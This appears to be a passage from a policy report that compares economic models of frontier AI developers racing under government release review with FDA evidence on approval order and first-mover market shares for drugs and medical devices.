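The assumption that work stops at submission comes from drug review, where a company cannot reformulate a drug while officials assess it. It fits AI less well, since Anthropic and OpenAI both reported making changes during their reviews. A rule might also stop work on the underlying model during review but let its developer keep improving the safeguards around it.

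There is a better argument that delays can backfire, but the effect is smaller. If a model stops earning at a fixed date because a newer generation replaces it, a delay shortens its selling period, and firms have a reason to make up some of the lost time by submitting earlier. For example, without discounting, a lone firm whose model earns money in proportion to its quality until time 5 submits at 1.50 if there is no delay. With a delay of 1, it submits at 1.31, and quality falls from 78 to 73 percent. The firm recovers only a fifth of the delay, so its model still launches later than it would have without one.

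Qi's case for a fixed standard does not depend on the faulty proof. If officials require 93 percent quality, neither firm can launch before time 2.64, so neither can launch first with a poor model. This requires officials to be able to measure quality. Qi points out that a standard they cannot define precisely may act as a delay instead, which is a risk for a framework whose contents most developers have not seen.

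### Fear of missing out, and waiting for someone else to go first

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that don't know whether their models are safe, whereas Qi's firms know how good their models are. Each firm can launch in the first period, or spend that period testing and launch in the second. An unsafe model causes a disaster when it launches, and the firm pays for part of the damage. If only one firm launches in the first period and its model is safe, it keeps a share k of the market, more than half, once its rival launches.

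Suppose testing is perfect, so a firm that waits learns whether its model is safe. The two firms' models are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. A safe model earns 1 per period, and a disaster loses the firm the same amount. A firm that launches early and alone then has an expected first-period payoff of 0.45 − 0.55, or −0.10. If both launch early, they split the market and each expects to lose 0.05. But launching early also brings a second-period gain of 0.45 × (k − 0.5).

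If k is 0.8, the gain is 0.135 and both firms launch early, whatever the other does. If k is 0.6, the gain is 0.045 and both wait. If k is 0.65, the gain is about 0.068, which is too little to justify launching early alone but enough if the rival does too. Both firms would then be better off waiting, but each may launch for fear that the other will. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. A government could stop it just by assuring each firm that the other won't launch early, because neither wants to launch alone.

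The opposite problem appears when testing is poor and the two models are alike. Each firm can then learn whether its own model is safe by watching the other launch, so each would rather let its rival take the risk. Choi and colleagues find that fewer firms may launch early than would maximize their joint profits. A lighter review for the second model would give firms another reason to wait.

### When rivals slow down together

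Developers compete on development speed as well as release dates. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the development race between two firms that can change their speed at any moment.

Each firm develops at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm goes above it, a disaster can strike at any time, with a probability that rises or stays level as the gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate a, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate b.

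Firms can restrain themselves through what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. The firm that is behind always runs at full speed. The leader runs to a chosen distance, possibly zero, beyond the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Two firms that are level and slightly above the threshold both pause until safety reaches them, then advance with it at speed g. If they are too far above the threshold, waiting isn't worthwhile and they race.

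Whether pacing is an equilibrium depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk.

- Below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- Between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

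The boundaries depend on how the growth from racing compares with the hazard. Racing instead of pacing raises a firm's speed by 1 − g. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(a − b), and when the hazard is lower than that, each does better by racing even if the other offers to slow down. If the rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down lowers its profit growth by (1 − g)a, so it will slow down only if the hazard exceeds that amount.

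With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider an effective hazard of 0.9 and a leader that is exactly at the safety threshold, slightly ahead of its rival. If the rival always races, the leader earns 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races. If the rival would pace too, the leader does better by slowing down. The same hazard can therefore lead to racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

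When firms start level on the threshold, joint racing is the only possible outcome if the hazard is below the lower boundary and firms discount the future heavily enough. In the example, this requires the discount rate and the effective hazard to add up to more than 5. More danger, more patience and faster safety research all favour pacing. Faster safety research does so because firms give up less speed by keeping to the threshold. But a racing equilibrium is still possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as development.

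Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between a firm's internal progress and its deployment of the model, which is when its rival can see that progress. During the lag, the firm can race unnoticed and build a lead that its rival cannot undo. In the intermediate range, if the hazard is capped, pacing is possible only if the lag is short enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, a discount rate of 3 and the other values as above, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 0.61, and it falls to about 0.09 if the hazard is 0.6.

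A release gate can lengthen this lag. If officials hold a finished model for three months and say nothing, rivals learn of the developer's progress three months later. This could make firms less willing to slow down, even though the wait was meant to slow the race. Disclosing the model at submission would avoid this, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the companies could report on internal progress.

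### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

A release gate could do little to slow developers if being first to market were only a small part of why they hurry. Gan (2026) separates their reasons for hurrying in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable during the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slowing down lowers the total risk of catastrophe because it lets safety knowledge accumulate, at least for the values Gan uses.

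Gan asks how much risk reduction a lab requires before it will accept one more month of delay. If one rule binds all the labs, a cut of 0.25 percent is enough, because the only cost of waiting is that profits arrive later. Racing labs require 8.3 percent, which has three parts:

- Discounting accounts for 0.25 percent, as before.
- Shared hazard adds 0.50 percent. Each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, so the danger must fall three times as much before slowing down seems worthwhile.
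- The contest adds 7.5 percent, because a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win the commercial prize.

In Gan's model, racing labs get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the best common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance. Removing only the contest would lower the risk to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between the two risks. If the shared hazard is removed first, however, removing the contest accounts for just 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent when the racing labs' risk starts at 25 percent instead of 75.

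The contest plays a large role partly because of the model's assumptions. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that figure. The 18 months and the 75 percent are also judgments, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Still, if labs in this model race that fast, discounting and shared hazard cannot be the only reasons.

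Delaying every lab's approval by the same amount would not weaken the race, since the odds of winning depend only on the gaps between the labs' arrival dates. Approving all the labs' models on the same date would weaken it only to the extent that the prize depends on public release. In Gan's model, the prize goes to labs that reach an advanced stage of AI sooner, and a lab can do that with AI models it never sells.

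Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but sets no limit on speed. In the model, if every lab uses 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the labs also race faster, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 percent. With the same share for safety and a common limit on speed, the risk falls to 4 percent. One lab that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would.

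*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares six rules for slowing a single lab. One sets a ceiling on monthly risk. A lab that reaches the ceiling slows just enough to stay there and moves the freed computing power into safety research. This rule works like a fixed standard because the lab's own safety record determines its speed. The paper also estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped, and concludes that the leader's regulator can delay it for about that long without losing the lead. A regulator that followed this reasoning would be applying a rival-linked gate to development itself, because the permitted pause would shrink whenever the rival got closer.

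### Letting defenders in first

The American order provides for "trusted partners" to get some models before the public does. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) ask how long such a head start should last when a model can both repair software and attack it. A lab chooses between releasing the model to everyone, giving it to defenders first, and withholding it from both sides. Defenders and attackers then race over the same software flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a working exploit, while a defender has to find it, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it, which takes about nine weeks on average.

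Because the defender's task is longer, giving both sides a better model does not help the defender much. When Landolt and colleagues switched both sides from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Claude Mythos Preview, attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 per round and the defender's losses hardly changed. Giving Mythos to defenders while attackers had only the previous model cut the defender's losses by more than a quarter. The best head start for Mythos was 24 weekly rounds, or about 168 days, compared with 13 days for OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6.

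The figure of 168 days is uncertain. Landolt and colleagues could not observe how well each AI model performs each step, so they had a language model estimate it by playing the role of five security experts. They also had to assume how much a week of delay harms the lab. The best window is only half as long with one software flaw instead of two. Their broader finding is more robust within their simulation model, where giving defenders early access was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of simulations.

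Gans (2026), a different economist from Gan, finds two complications in a similar contest between a bank and an attacker in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*. An attacker who expects the bank to repair its software hurries to strike first, and a shorter window can be better because everyone else loses out while they wait. AI Futures Notes tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. Its author accepts that delay can make sense for someone focused on human misuse over weeks or months, which is what Landolt and colleagues model, but also worries that a few people could gain extreme power from AI that others cannot use.

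Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to future work, and it could change the answer considerably. The head start protects defenders only while attackers lack an equally good model. If another lab releases one to the public, that protection ends, and the first lab loses sales by holding its model back without making anyone safer. Officials would then have a sound security reason to allow the first model's public release early. But labs that foresaw this would know that one early public release could end the head start for everyone.

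### Predictions that older markets can test

Waiting periods provide the clearest test. Qi predicts that firms facing a compulsory delay will submit earlier and sell worse products, while the corrected equations predict that neither will change unless the product has a limited selling period. Drug patents expire on fixed dates, so drug companies should respond to a longer review by submitting somewhat earlier, though by less than the length of the delay.

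| Condition | What the models predict | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Being first brings a large, lasting share | Firms submit earlier, with less finished products | Submission dates and quality do not change with the size of the reward |
| Rivals are nearly level | They rush more than a firm with a clear lead | Clear leaders rush just as much |
| All rivals get approval on the same date | The rush to submit first fades, but a slow firm can delay the others | Firms still hurry to submit ahead of rivals who will launch with them |
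| Officials require set evidence | Firms cannot gain a lead with an unfinished product | Firms often submit early with weak evidence and still win approval first |
| Followers get an easier review | Some firms wait for a rival to go first | Firms hurry to be first even when the second review is much easier |

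## Order of entry in drug and device review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new drugs before sale since 1938 and high-risk medical devices since 1976. In its records, the first drug for a disease was approved a little faster, on average, than later ones, but the first high-risk device of a given type took about seven months longer than the next.

### How the FDA reviews a drug and a device

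A company normally tests a new drug on people in three phases. Phase I, with 20 to 80 people, is for finding side effects. Phase II, with up to a few hundred, is for finding signs that the drug works, and Phase III, with up to about 3,000, is for confirming that it is safe and effective. The company then submits a New Drug Application with the trial results, the proposed label and details of how it will make the drug. Specialist teams at the FDA assess each part and may ask for more information. According to ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), the trials can take up to nine years and the review more than a year.

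High-risk devices, such as pacemakers and artificial heart valves, go through a similar process called premarket approval. Stern (2014) explains in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology* that the evidence is much less standardized. No single trial design suits both a heart valve and a breast implant, so the rules allow several kinds of study, including some without a matched control group. Rising and Moscovitch (2015), in *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, examined 27 devices given priority review and found that their main trials lasted from three months to about seven years. The FDA usually sends a company at least two rounds of questions before deciding on its application.

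Most researchers measure the approval lag from submission to approval. This measure excludes the trials, which have traditionally taken more than half of a drug's time to market. It includes the time a company spends answering the FDA's questions, so a company that submits a hurried application may cause part of its own lag.

### Later drugs wait longer

The main study of order of entry in drugs is *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and six co-authors. It examined 1,080 drugs with new active ingredients that companies submitted between 1950 and 2006 and the FDA later approved. The study used duration analysis, which estimates how factors change the chance that a drug still under review will win approval at a given moment. A drug waited longer when more drugs for the same disease had come before it. An increase of one standard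 deviation in the logarithm of the order of entry was associated with 3.6 more months of review.

This figure doesn't make clear how much a company gains by being first instead of second. On a logarithmic scale, going from first to second counts as much as going from tenth to twentieth. If the drugs were spread out as in one of Carpenter's earlier datasets, one standard deviation is roughly the step from second to fifth, and the second drug would wait almost three months longer than the first. But Stern, describing the same study, puts the second drug's extra wait at just over a week, presumably using a version of the analysis in which every place counts equally.

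Stern also reran the analysis on 693 of Carpenter's drugs and found that each later place in the order of entry added about 2 percent to the review time, or two weeks on an average review of 23.5 months. Among drugs beyond sixth place, the effect was about 3 percent per place, although the difference is within the margin of error. In this sample, then, a company gained about as much by being fifth instead of sixth as by being first instead of second.

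One explanation for why a regulator would hurry the first drug is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own interests and established firms get protection from newcomers. Carpenter and co-authors favour another explanation, pressure from patients. When a disease has no treatment, patients and their advocates push hard for approval. Once a drug is available, many of them have what they need and the pressure drops.

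Suppose 1,000 people have a disease and the first drug works for 60 percent of them. It helps 600 people and leaves 400 without an effective treatment. If a better drug then works for 80 percent of those 400, it helps 320 more people. The FDA is therefore under less pressure to approve the second drug quickly, even though it is better.

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) shows mathematically that a regulator can favor early entrants even if no company has any political influence. In the model, the regulator watches noisy evidence of harm build up during the review and decides when to approve the drug. Approving a dangerous drug damages the regulator's reputation in a way that a later recall cannot undo, so waiting for more evidence has value. Delay also hurts the regulator politically, especially when many patients lack a treatment. More patients lack one when the first drugs are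 under review, so the regulator approves early entrants after a shorter review, even when it knows that later ones are better.

AIDS drugs fit this account. After the FDA approved the first treatment, AZT, in 1987, political pressure for approvals fell, and the agency took longer to review later treatments until at least 1992, although some were arguably better. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) report further evidence in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, a study of 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. Drugs for diseases that the *Washington Post* covered more often got faster reviews, but the effect of corporate lobbying disappeared in most versions of the analysis once they accounted for how many drugs a company had submitted before. The FDA also approved foreign companies' drugs about two months faster than American companies' drugs, which would be surprising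 if American industry controlled the agency.

In the 2010 study, the effect of order likewise depended on characteristics of the disease, not the company. It grew stronger after a 1962 law required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. A 1992 law that began charging companies fees for reviews did not change it.

The first drug for a disease may also be unusually important. Dranove and Meltzer (1994), in *Do Important Drugs Reach the Market Sooner?*, measured the time from a drug's first patent application worldwide to its FDA approval. That time rose from 3.5 to 13.5 years after 1962, but companies developed the more important drugs faster, and the FDA approved them faster. Dranove and Meltzer conclude that other researchers have probably overstated the harm from approval lags, since the most important drugs are delayed the least. Their measure covers development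 as well as review, so some of the speed may come from companies hurrying their most valuable drugs.

### The first device of its type waits seven months more

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found the opposite pattern in devices. The dissertation contains an earlier version of the study with the same main result. It covers 847 high-risk devices that companies submitted between 1977 and 2007, which the FDA had sorted into 249 product codes, narrow categories of devices with similar design and function. One such category is drug-eluting stents, small tubes that hold an artery open and release a drug.

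Stern compared the first device in each code with the first one submitted after that pioneer's approval. The pioneers spent 7.2 months longer in review, an increase of about 40 percent (34 percent when measured as a difference in logarithms). The delay fell almost entirely on the pioneer. Review times for the second, third and later devices did not differ significantly from one another.

At a discount rate of 11.5 percent, the delay costs at least 6.7 million dollars, or about 7 percent of the average 94 million dollar cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Stern also estimates that the delay costs about 8 percent of a device's lifetime revenue. This estimate is rougher because it takes the share of the manufacturer Medtronic's 2013 revenue that came from products less than three years old, 38 percent, and treats it as the share of revenue that each product earns in its first three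 years. It also assumes that the delay destroys early sales instead of postponing them, which is true only if newer products replace the device on a date that the delay does not change.

The delay may occur because the FDA has to learn how a new technology works, what evidence to ask for, or both. Stern tried to separate these two kinds of learning using heart devices, because the FDA sometimes creates a new product code for a familiar technology. For example, it approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. Years later it put defibrillators with a different arrangement of electrodes under a new code.

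The first device in a new code took five to seven months longer even when the FDA had already approved a similar technology. Once Stern accounted for this, being the first device with a given function made no detectable difference. But the comparison covered only eight functional categories, and its margin of error was about 11 months either way, so new technology could still cause a substantial delay that this test was too small to detect.

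The evidence on published guidance is more direct. The FDA received its first application for a drug-eluting stent in 2002 but did not publish its review criteria until 2008, after it had received applications for five different stents. Stern compared reviews of four groups of heart devices before and after guidance was published.

| Device | Average review before guidance | Average review after guidance |
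|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | 15.4 months | 8.8 months |
| Other stents in blood vessels | 13.5 months | 8.0 months |
| Heart valves | 11.8 months | 9.0 months |
| Catheter ablation devices | 14.3 months | 9.4 months |

Stern's most cautious estimate, based on matching these devices with similar ones that had no guidance, was that guidance shortened reviews by 6.1 months, or 41 percent. That may still be too high. Only 15 devices were submitted after guidance, and some slow reviews from the same period may be missing from the data. Stern ended the main dataset in 2007 because slow reviews from later years might still be unfinished, and the earliest of the four guidance documents dates from 2008. The FDA may also have published guidance once its reviewers had worked out what to ask for, in which case reviews would have sped up somewhat without it.

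Even so, unclear requirements would plausibly delay a company by months. Stern cites Acorn Cardiovascular, which thought it was close to approval in 2002 for a device that shrinks enlarged hearts. The FDA instead recommended a much larger trial, which took another three years and cost $30 million.

Delays like this should be hardest on small companies, which have less money to live on while they wait. Stern found that, depending on the definition, small private companies made up 7 to 17 percent of pioneers among heart device makers and 14 to 23 percent of followers. The gap is statistically weak, and it is clearest under definitions that exclude companies later bought by a larger firm. Those definitions may leave out some successful small pioneers, because such companies are attractive to buy. When Stern counted companies by their position a year before they applied, the gap could easily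 have been chance.

Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* provides stronger evidence that the burden of review affects who enters. When the FDA moved types of devices to lighter regulation, the number of entrants submitting their first device rose by 600 percent, and entry by established companies rose about fivefold.

### Does a slower review make companies wait for someone else?

Stern's model combines the two patterns. In simplified form, the review time of the nth product is

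base time + g × (n − 1), plus D if n = 1

Each later product takes an extra time g to review compared with the one before it, because the regulator feels less urgency. The first product takes an extra time D, because the regulator has to learn how to review it. The first product gets through review faster than the second if D is smaller than g. For drugs, g is about half a month and D seems to be close to zero. For devices, D is about seven months and g is too small to detect.

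The drug pattern gives companies a small incentive to hurry. Stern estimates that a company that overtakes one rival gains about two weeks in a review of nearly two years. The company could also get a place in the FDA's breakthrough programme, which has offered extra guidance from senior regulators since 2012. The programme covers drugs for serious conditions that lack an effective treatment, and early evidence must suggest that the drug is a substantial improvement over what exists. A rival's earlier approval can raise the standard for later drugs, so entry to the programme depends partly on what rivals have done, which favours the leader.

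Device companies seem to benefit from waiting, but this depends on when the FDA can use what it learns. Suppose two companies finish similar devices on the same day. Pioneers in Stern's data waited an average of 21.5 months for approval, and a follower would wait 7.2 months less.

| Company | Submits | Review | On sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | Month 0 | 21.5 months | Month 21.5 |
| Rival that waits for the pioneer's approval | Month 21.5 | 14.3 months | Month 35.8 |
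| Rival that waits one month, if the FDA can already use what it has learned | Month 1 | 14.3 months | Month 15.3 |

A company that waits for its rival's approval gets a shorter review but reaches the market more than a year later. It might still wait, because the pioneer bears the expense of finding out what the FDA requires. Waiting could get it to market first only if it benefited from the FDA's learning while the pioneer's review was still going on. This does not seem to happen often, since pioneers had the market to themselves for an average of 3.8 years (2.8 years for heart devices). Asked in 2013 whether the advantages of entering first could make up for the slower review, Stern answered "absolutely", but added that the approval process shortens a pioneer's time alone on the market. These averages do not measure how much early sales are worth.

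Another part of Stern's dissertation suggests that companies benefit when a rival goes first. The FDA often asks panels of outside experts to vote on new products, and some of these experts have financial ties to industry. Stern looked at the votes of 1,545 experts at 110 meetings. Those with ties were about 18 percent more likely than others to support a new device, but no more likely to support a new drug. Surprisingly, the device result came from experts with ties to the applicant's competitors. Approving the applicant's device could clear the way for a later one from the company they have ties to, which would explain why the pattern appears only for devices, where pioneers face a delay. But Stern treats the result as preliminary, and these experts might just be more enthusiastic about medical devices.

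None of this shows whether companies submitted devices later than they would have without rivals. The clearest sign that companies respond to review times comes from drugs. The Mercatus Center reports that when past reviews in a disease category were twice as long, companies had about six fewer drugs in development for that category. Review times could therefore affect how many companies compete as well as how fast they develop products.

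### How first products differ from later ones

Companies do not enter markets in random order, so a difference in review times may come from the products themselves. With drugs, the main concern is that diseases without any treatment may be more serious, and the FDA may hurry every drug for them. When Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues added 13 broad disease categories to their analysis, the effect of order disappeared. They argue that these categories were too crude, since one covered both pneumonia and head lice. Stern compared drugs within 187 much narrower groups and still found an effect, which makes it less likely that differences between diseases explain the whole effect.

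Stern also accounted for whether a drug had priority review. This helps separate the effect of entry order from that of medical need, but it may hide part of the effect of order. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues found that later drugs were less likely to get priority status, which the FDA decides before the full review begins.

For devices, the bigger concern is that some pioneers may have been harder to review. Stern's main comparison included roughly 240 pioneers but only about 100 followers, so more than half of the pioneers had no clear follower. Rivals may have avoided some of these devices because they were hard to test or had little commercial promise. If such devices also had slow reviews, the average pioneer would look slower than the pioneers that rivals wanted to copy. However, later devices still tended to get through review faster when Stern compared products within the same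 code.

The largest studies also leave out products that never won approval. When Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues added unapproved drugs to their data, the estimated advantage of large companies roughly doubled. A pioneer that gave up after years of questions from the FDA does not appear in Stern's data, so the true delay from going first could be longer than 7.2 months.

Racing could also cause long reviews. If two companies are nearly tied, each may submit early with gaps in its evidence, and the FDA will ask for what is missing. The pioneer's review would then take longer than the follower's because the follower had more time to prepare. Stern had no data on how much of the delay came from requests for more information, so this explanation remains possible.

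### The leading AI model as the reviewer's first case

The most capable AI model at any time is also likely to be the first of its kind that government reviewers have seen. In this respect, the reviews of June 2026 look more like device reviews than drug reviews. There was no published standard, so Anthropic and the officials had to work out what would be good enough during the review of Claude Fable 5. The restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then lasted six days less, which is consistent with officials having learned from the first review. But two cases prove very little, and the first restriction may have lasted longer because Anthropic also had a reported bypass to fix.

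The pressure that speeds up review of the first drug for a disease may be weaker for AI, or even reversed. The first drug helps patients who have no alternative. The first model that can carry out serious cyberattacks may help defenders, but it also creates a new danger, and a second model with the same ability adds less danger. Officials who want to protect their reputations therefore have more reason to review the first model slowly. The leader's review takes even longer if officials are still learning how to test such a model.

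A regulator's experience with a company may also speed up review. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues found that a drug company with about six more previous submissions than another got through review about three months faster. They attribute this mainly to the FDA's familiarity with the company, which makes it less uncertain about the company's products. Anthropic and OpenAI could gain a similar advantage over newer developers by going through more reviews. But this advantage depends on keeping the officials who remember those reviews, and the American testing centre had trouble keeping its leaders in 2026.

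If unclear requirements cause most of the delay, publishing them early would remove much of the penalty for going first without rewarding a developer for rushing. But guidance on drug-eluting stents came six years after the first application, too late to help the pioneer. An AI model may have a successor within months, so guidance based on one model could arrive after the next has reached review. Each new leader would then face the same kind of delay as the device pioneer, unless officials described the evidence they want in terms that also apply to future models.

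## What being first to market is worth in drugs

A faster review helps a drug company only if an earlier launch is worth money. Economists usually measure the value of launching earlier within a class, a group of drugs that treat the same condition in the same way. They estimate how a class's sales divide between the first drug, the second and so on, after allowing for price, advertising and quality. In a class of two similar drugs, the estimates imply that the first gets between 54 and 63 percent of sales. A better drug that arrives years later can still outsell it.

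### How similar drugs divide a market

Régnier and Ridley (2015), in *Forecasting Market Share in the United States Pharmaceutical Market*, studied 50 drugs that the FDA approved between 1988 and 2009. In their classes, 29 of these drugs came second, 13 third and 8 fourth. To separate timing from quality, Régnier and Ridley kept almost entirely to drugs that American and French authorities considered little or no improvement on existing ones. They measured the highest monthly share of prescriptions that each drug reached in its first four years. For a second drug, they estimated

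peak share = 0.23 + 0.46 × (share of promotional spending) − 0.009 × (quarters behind the first drug) − 0.06 if a third drug arrives

Suppose two companies spend equally on promotion and the second launches its drug just after the first. The equation gives the second drug a 46 percent share and the first 54 percent. If the second drug is two years late, its share falls to 39 percent and the first drug's rises to 61 percent.

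A drug's order of entry matters more than its exact launch date. A drug that enters third instead of second loses 18 percentage points of market share, even with equal promotion. By comparison, the second drug loses 0.9 points for each quarter of delay, and could offset that by raising its share of promotional spending by two points. A third drug loses about 0.2 points per quarter, and a fourth has no measurable loss.

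Berndt, Bui and colleagues (1996), in *The Roles of Marketing, Product Quality, and Price Competition*, followed one class of ulcer drugs month by month from 1977 to 1993. The four drugs in the class, Tagamet, Zantac, Pepcid and Axid, heal ulcers by reducing stomach acid. With price, marketing and quality held constant, each later drug could expect sales about 40 percent lower than those of the drug that entered the market before it.

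*Order of Market Entry*, a review of marketing research, reports a smaller penalty for later entry in ulcer drugs and packaged consumer goods. Each product's market share is roughly the first product's share divided by the square root of its place in the order of entry, so the second drug sells 29 percent less than the first. The two results may differ only because researchers interpreted the same coefficient, about −0.5, in different ways. It means a loss of about 40 percent per step if it applies to the order of entry itself, and it produces the square-root rule if it applies to the logarithm of that order.

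| Estimate, for similar drugs | Shares in a class of two | Shares in a class of three |
|---|---|---|
| Régnier and Ridley, equal promotion and launches close together | 54 / 46 | 47 / 32 / 20 |
| Square-root rule | 59 / 41 | 44 / 31 / 25 |
| Berndt and colleagues, 40 percent less at each step | 62.5 / 37.5 | 51 / 31 / 18 |

In Qi's model, giving the leader even a 54 percent share moves its launch from 2.40 to 1.15 and cuts its quality from 91 to 68 percent.

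None of these figures is precise. Berndt and colleagues had 255 monthly observations but only four drugs, so anything else that set Tagamet apart from Pepcid could be mistaken for an effect of launch order. Régnier and Ridley's sample contained no first drugs, so the first drug's share in the table is what remains after subtracting the other drugs' shares. Estimates of a drug's share from their equation are typically off by 2.9 percentage points, not much less than the 4 points by which the first of two drugs beats an equal split. Régnier also worked for the drug company Novartis.

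Other estimates are further apart. Yan (2018), in *Order of Entry Effect and Effects of Drug Relabeling*, found that first movers held about 23 percentage points more of the market than followers during their first five years. McKinsey's *Pharma's first-to-market advantage* covers 492 launches in 131 classes and puts the average advantage at only 6 points, apparently compared with an equal split. Large drug companies that came first gained more than ten points, while smaller ones ended up with less than an equal share. Some of the apparent advantage of being first may therefore come from having a big sales force.

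### How long the lead has to be

Consultancies have found that the advantage of being first depends on the length of the lead. McKinsey found a fairly sizable advantage when the first drug was at least three years ahead, and warned that companies easily overrate being first when the gap is under two years. According to L.E.K. Consulting, drugs that launch more than two years after the first can still succeed, but those that do are almost always clearly safer or more effective.

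Schulze and Ringel, of the Boston Consulting Group, compared timing with quality in a 2013 study of 53 drugs in 15 classes. According to Reuters Events' *Which Is More Important for Commercial Success*, a medically strong drug achieved 38 percent of its potential value if it launched two to five years after the first drug, and about 17 percent if it launched more than five years after. This loss is much steeper than Régnier and Ridley's 0.9 points per quarter, perhaps because a drug that arrives five years late usually has several rivals ahead of it. The 15 classes were also unusual, since each had at least one drug with annual sales of $600 million or more.

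*Size and dynamics of order-of-entry effects in pharmaceutical markets* finds that early drugs' advantages build up after launch and then slowly decline, and that some advantage remains even for the sixth drug in a class. A company with a lead of a few weeks has little time to build an advantage before its rival arrives.

If the drug figures are a guide, a government rule that shortens the leader's lead but leaves the order of release alone would do little to stop companies rushing for market share, as in Qi's model. Cutting a lead from four months to one would raise the second drug's peak share by less than one percentage point, whereas reversing the order of two close rivals would move about eight points from one to the other. However, peak share leaves out the sales a company makes while it is alone on the market.

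### When the later drug is better

Zantac reached the American market in mid-1983, six years after Tagamet, and cost 56 percent more. After a year it had about a quarter of the two drugs' combined sales. It overtook Tagamet in January 1988. By May 1993 four drugs were competing, and Zantac had 55 percent of the market, compared with Tagamet's 21 percent.

Berndt and colleagues attribute this partly to marketing. Zantac's maker, Glaxo, had a second sales force through a partner company, and in the launch month their representatives spent over 350,000 minutes talking to doctors about the drug, compared with a peak of about 180,000 for Tagamet's launch. Zantac also won approval for treating acid reflux five years before Tagamet did, and it had fewer known interactions with other drugs. Its less frequent dosing, which the sales representatives stressed, had no measurable effect on sales.

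Being first also made marketing cheaper. One, two and three years after launch, Tagamet had needed the least sales time per unit sold, and each later drug had needed more than the one before. A follower that matches the pioneer's market share may therefore still earn less.

But the pioneer's faults also came to light first. By June 1983, before Zantac had been on sale for long, the FDA had reports of ten drug interactions with Tagamet. Berndt and colleagues point out that some of the apparent difference in side effects may reflect only how long doctors had used each drug. Glaxo's representatives could tell doctors about problems that had appeared only because Tagamet had been on sale for six years.

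According to Reuters Events, the cholesterol drug Lipitor was the fifth in its class and launched nine years after the first, but its peak annual sales were twice those of any of the others.

These cases weaken the argument for launching a crude product early. In Qi's model, a follower gets the same share of the market no matter how much better its product is. If a clearly better follower can take customers from the leader, as Zantac did, a company loses less by waiting and risks more by launching too soon. The incentive to launch early should then be strongest where buyers cannot easily tell which product is better.

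Industry analysts disagree about whether being first matters more or less than it used to. Schulze and Ringel say that having the best drug was historically as good as having the first one, but that this is less true now. Citeline's *The Shrinking Value Of Best-In-Class And First-In-Class Drugs* argues that neither advantage lasts as long as it once did and that smart followers can do as well for less money. Reuters Events' summary of Schulze and Ringel does not help settle this, because it gives the loss in best-case value for a first drug of average quality as 8 percent in one place and 60 percent in another.

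### Most followers were already on their way

DiMasi and Faden (2011), in *Competitiveness in Follow-on Drug R&D*, examined five decades of development and patent records and concluded that companies developing drugs in the same class are racing each other. Critics of the industry often describe the later drugs in a class as copies of a proven success. If they were, the first company would have had no close rival when it applied for approval, and a change in review times could not have altered which drug reached the market first.

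DiMasi and Paquette (2004), in *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development*, had reached the same conclusion from 72 drug classes with 235 later drugs. They checked how far along in development each later drug was when the FDA approved the first drug in its class.

| First drug in the class approved | Later drugs already tested in people | Later drugs already in Phase III |
|---|---|---|
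| 1960s | 17% | 3% |
| 1970s | 27% | 13% |
| 1985–1989 | 67% | 39% |
| 1995–1998 | 96% | 67% |

An update from the same research centre, at Tufts University, covers newer classes, in which the first drug was approved between 2005 and 2011. Mezher (2015), in *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals*, reports that 90 percent of the later drugs in these classes had at least reached Phase I when the first was approved, and 57 percent had reached Phase III. All the later drugs already had a patent application somewhere in the world by that point, according to Pharmafile's *Drugs later in development 'winning the race to market'* (2015).

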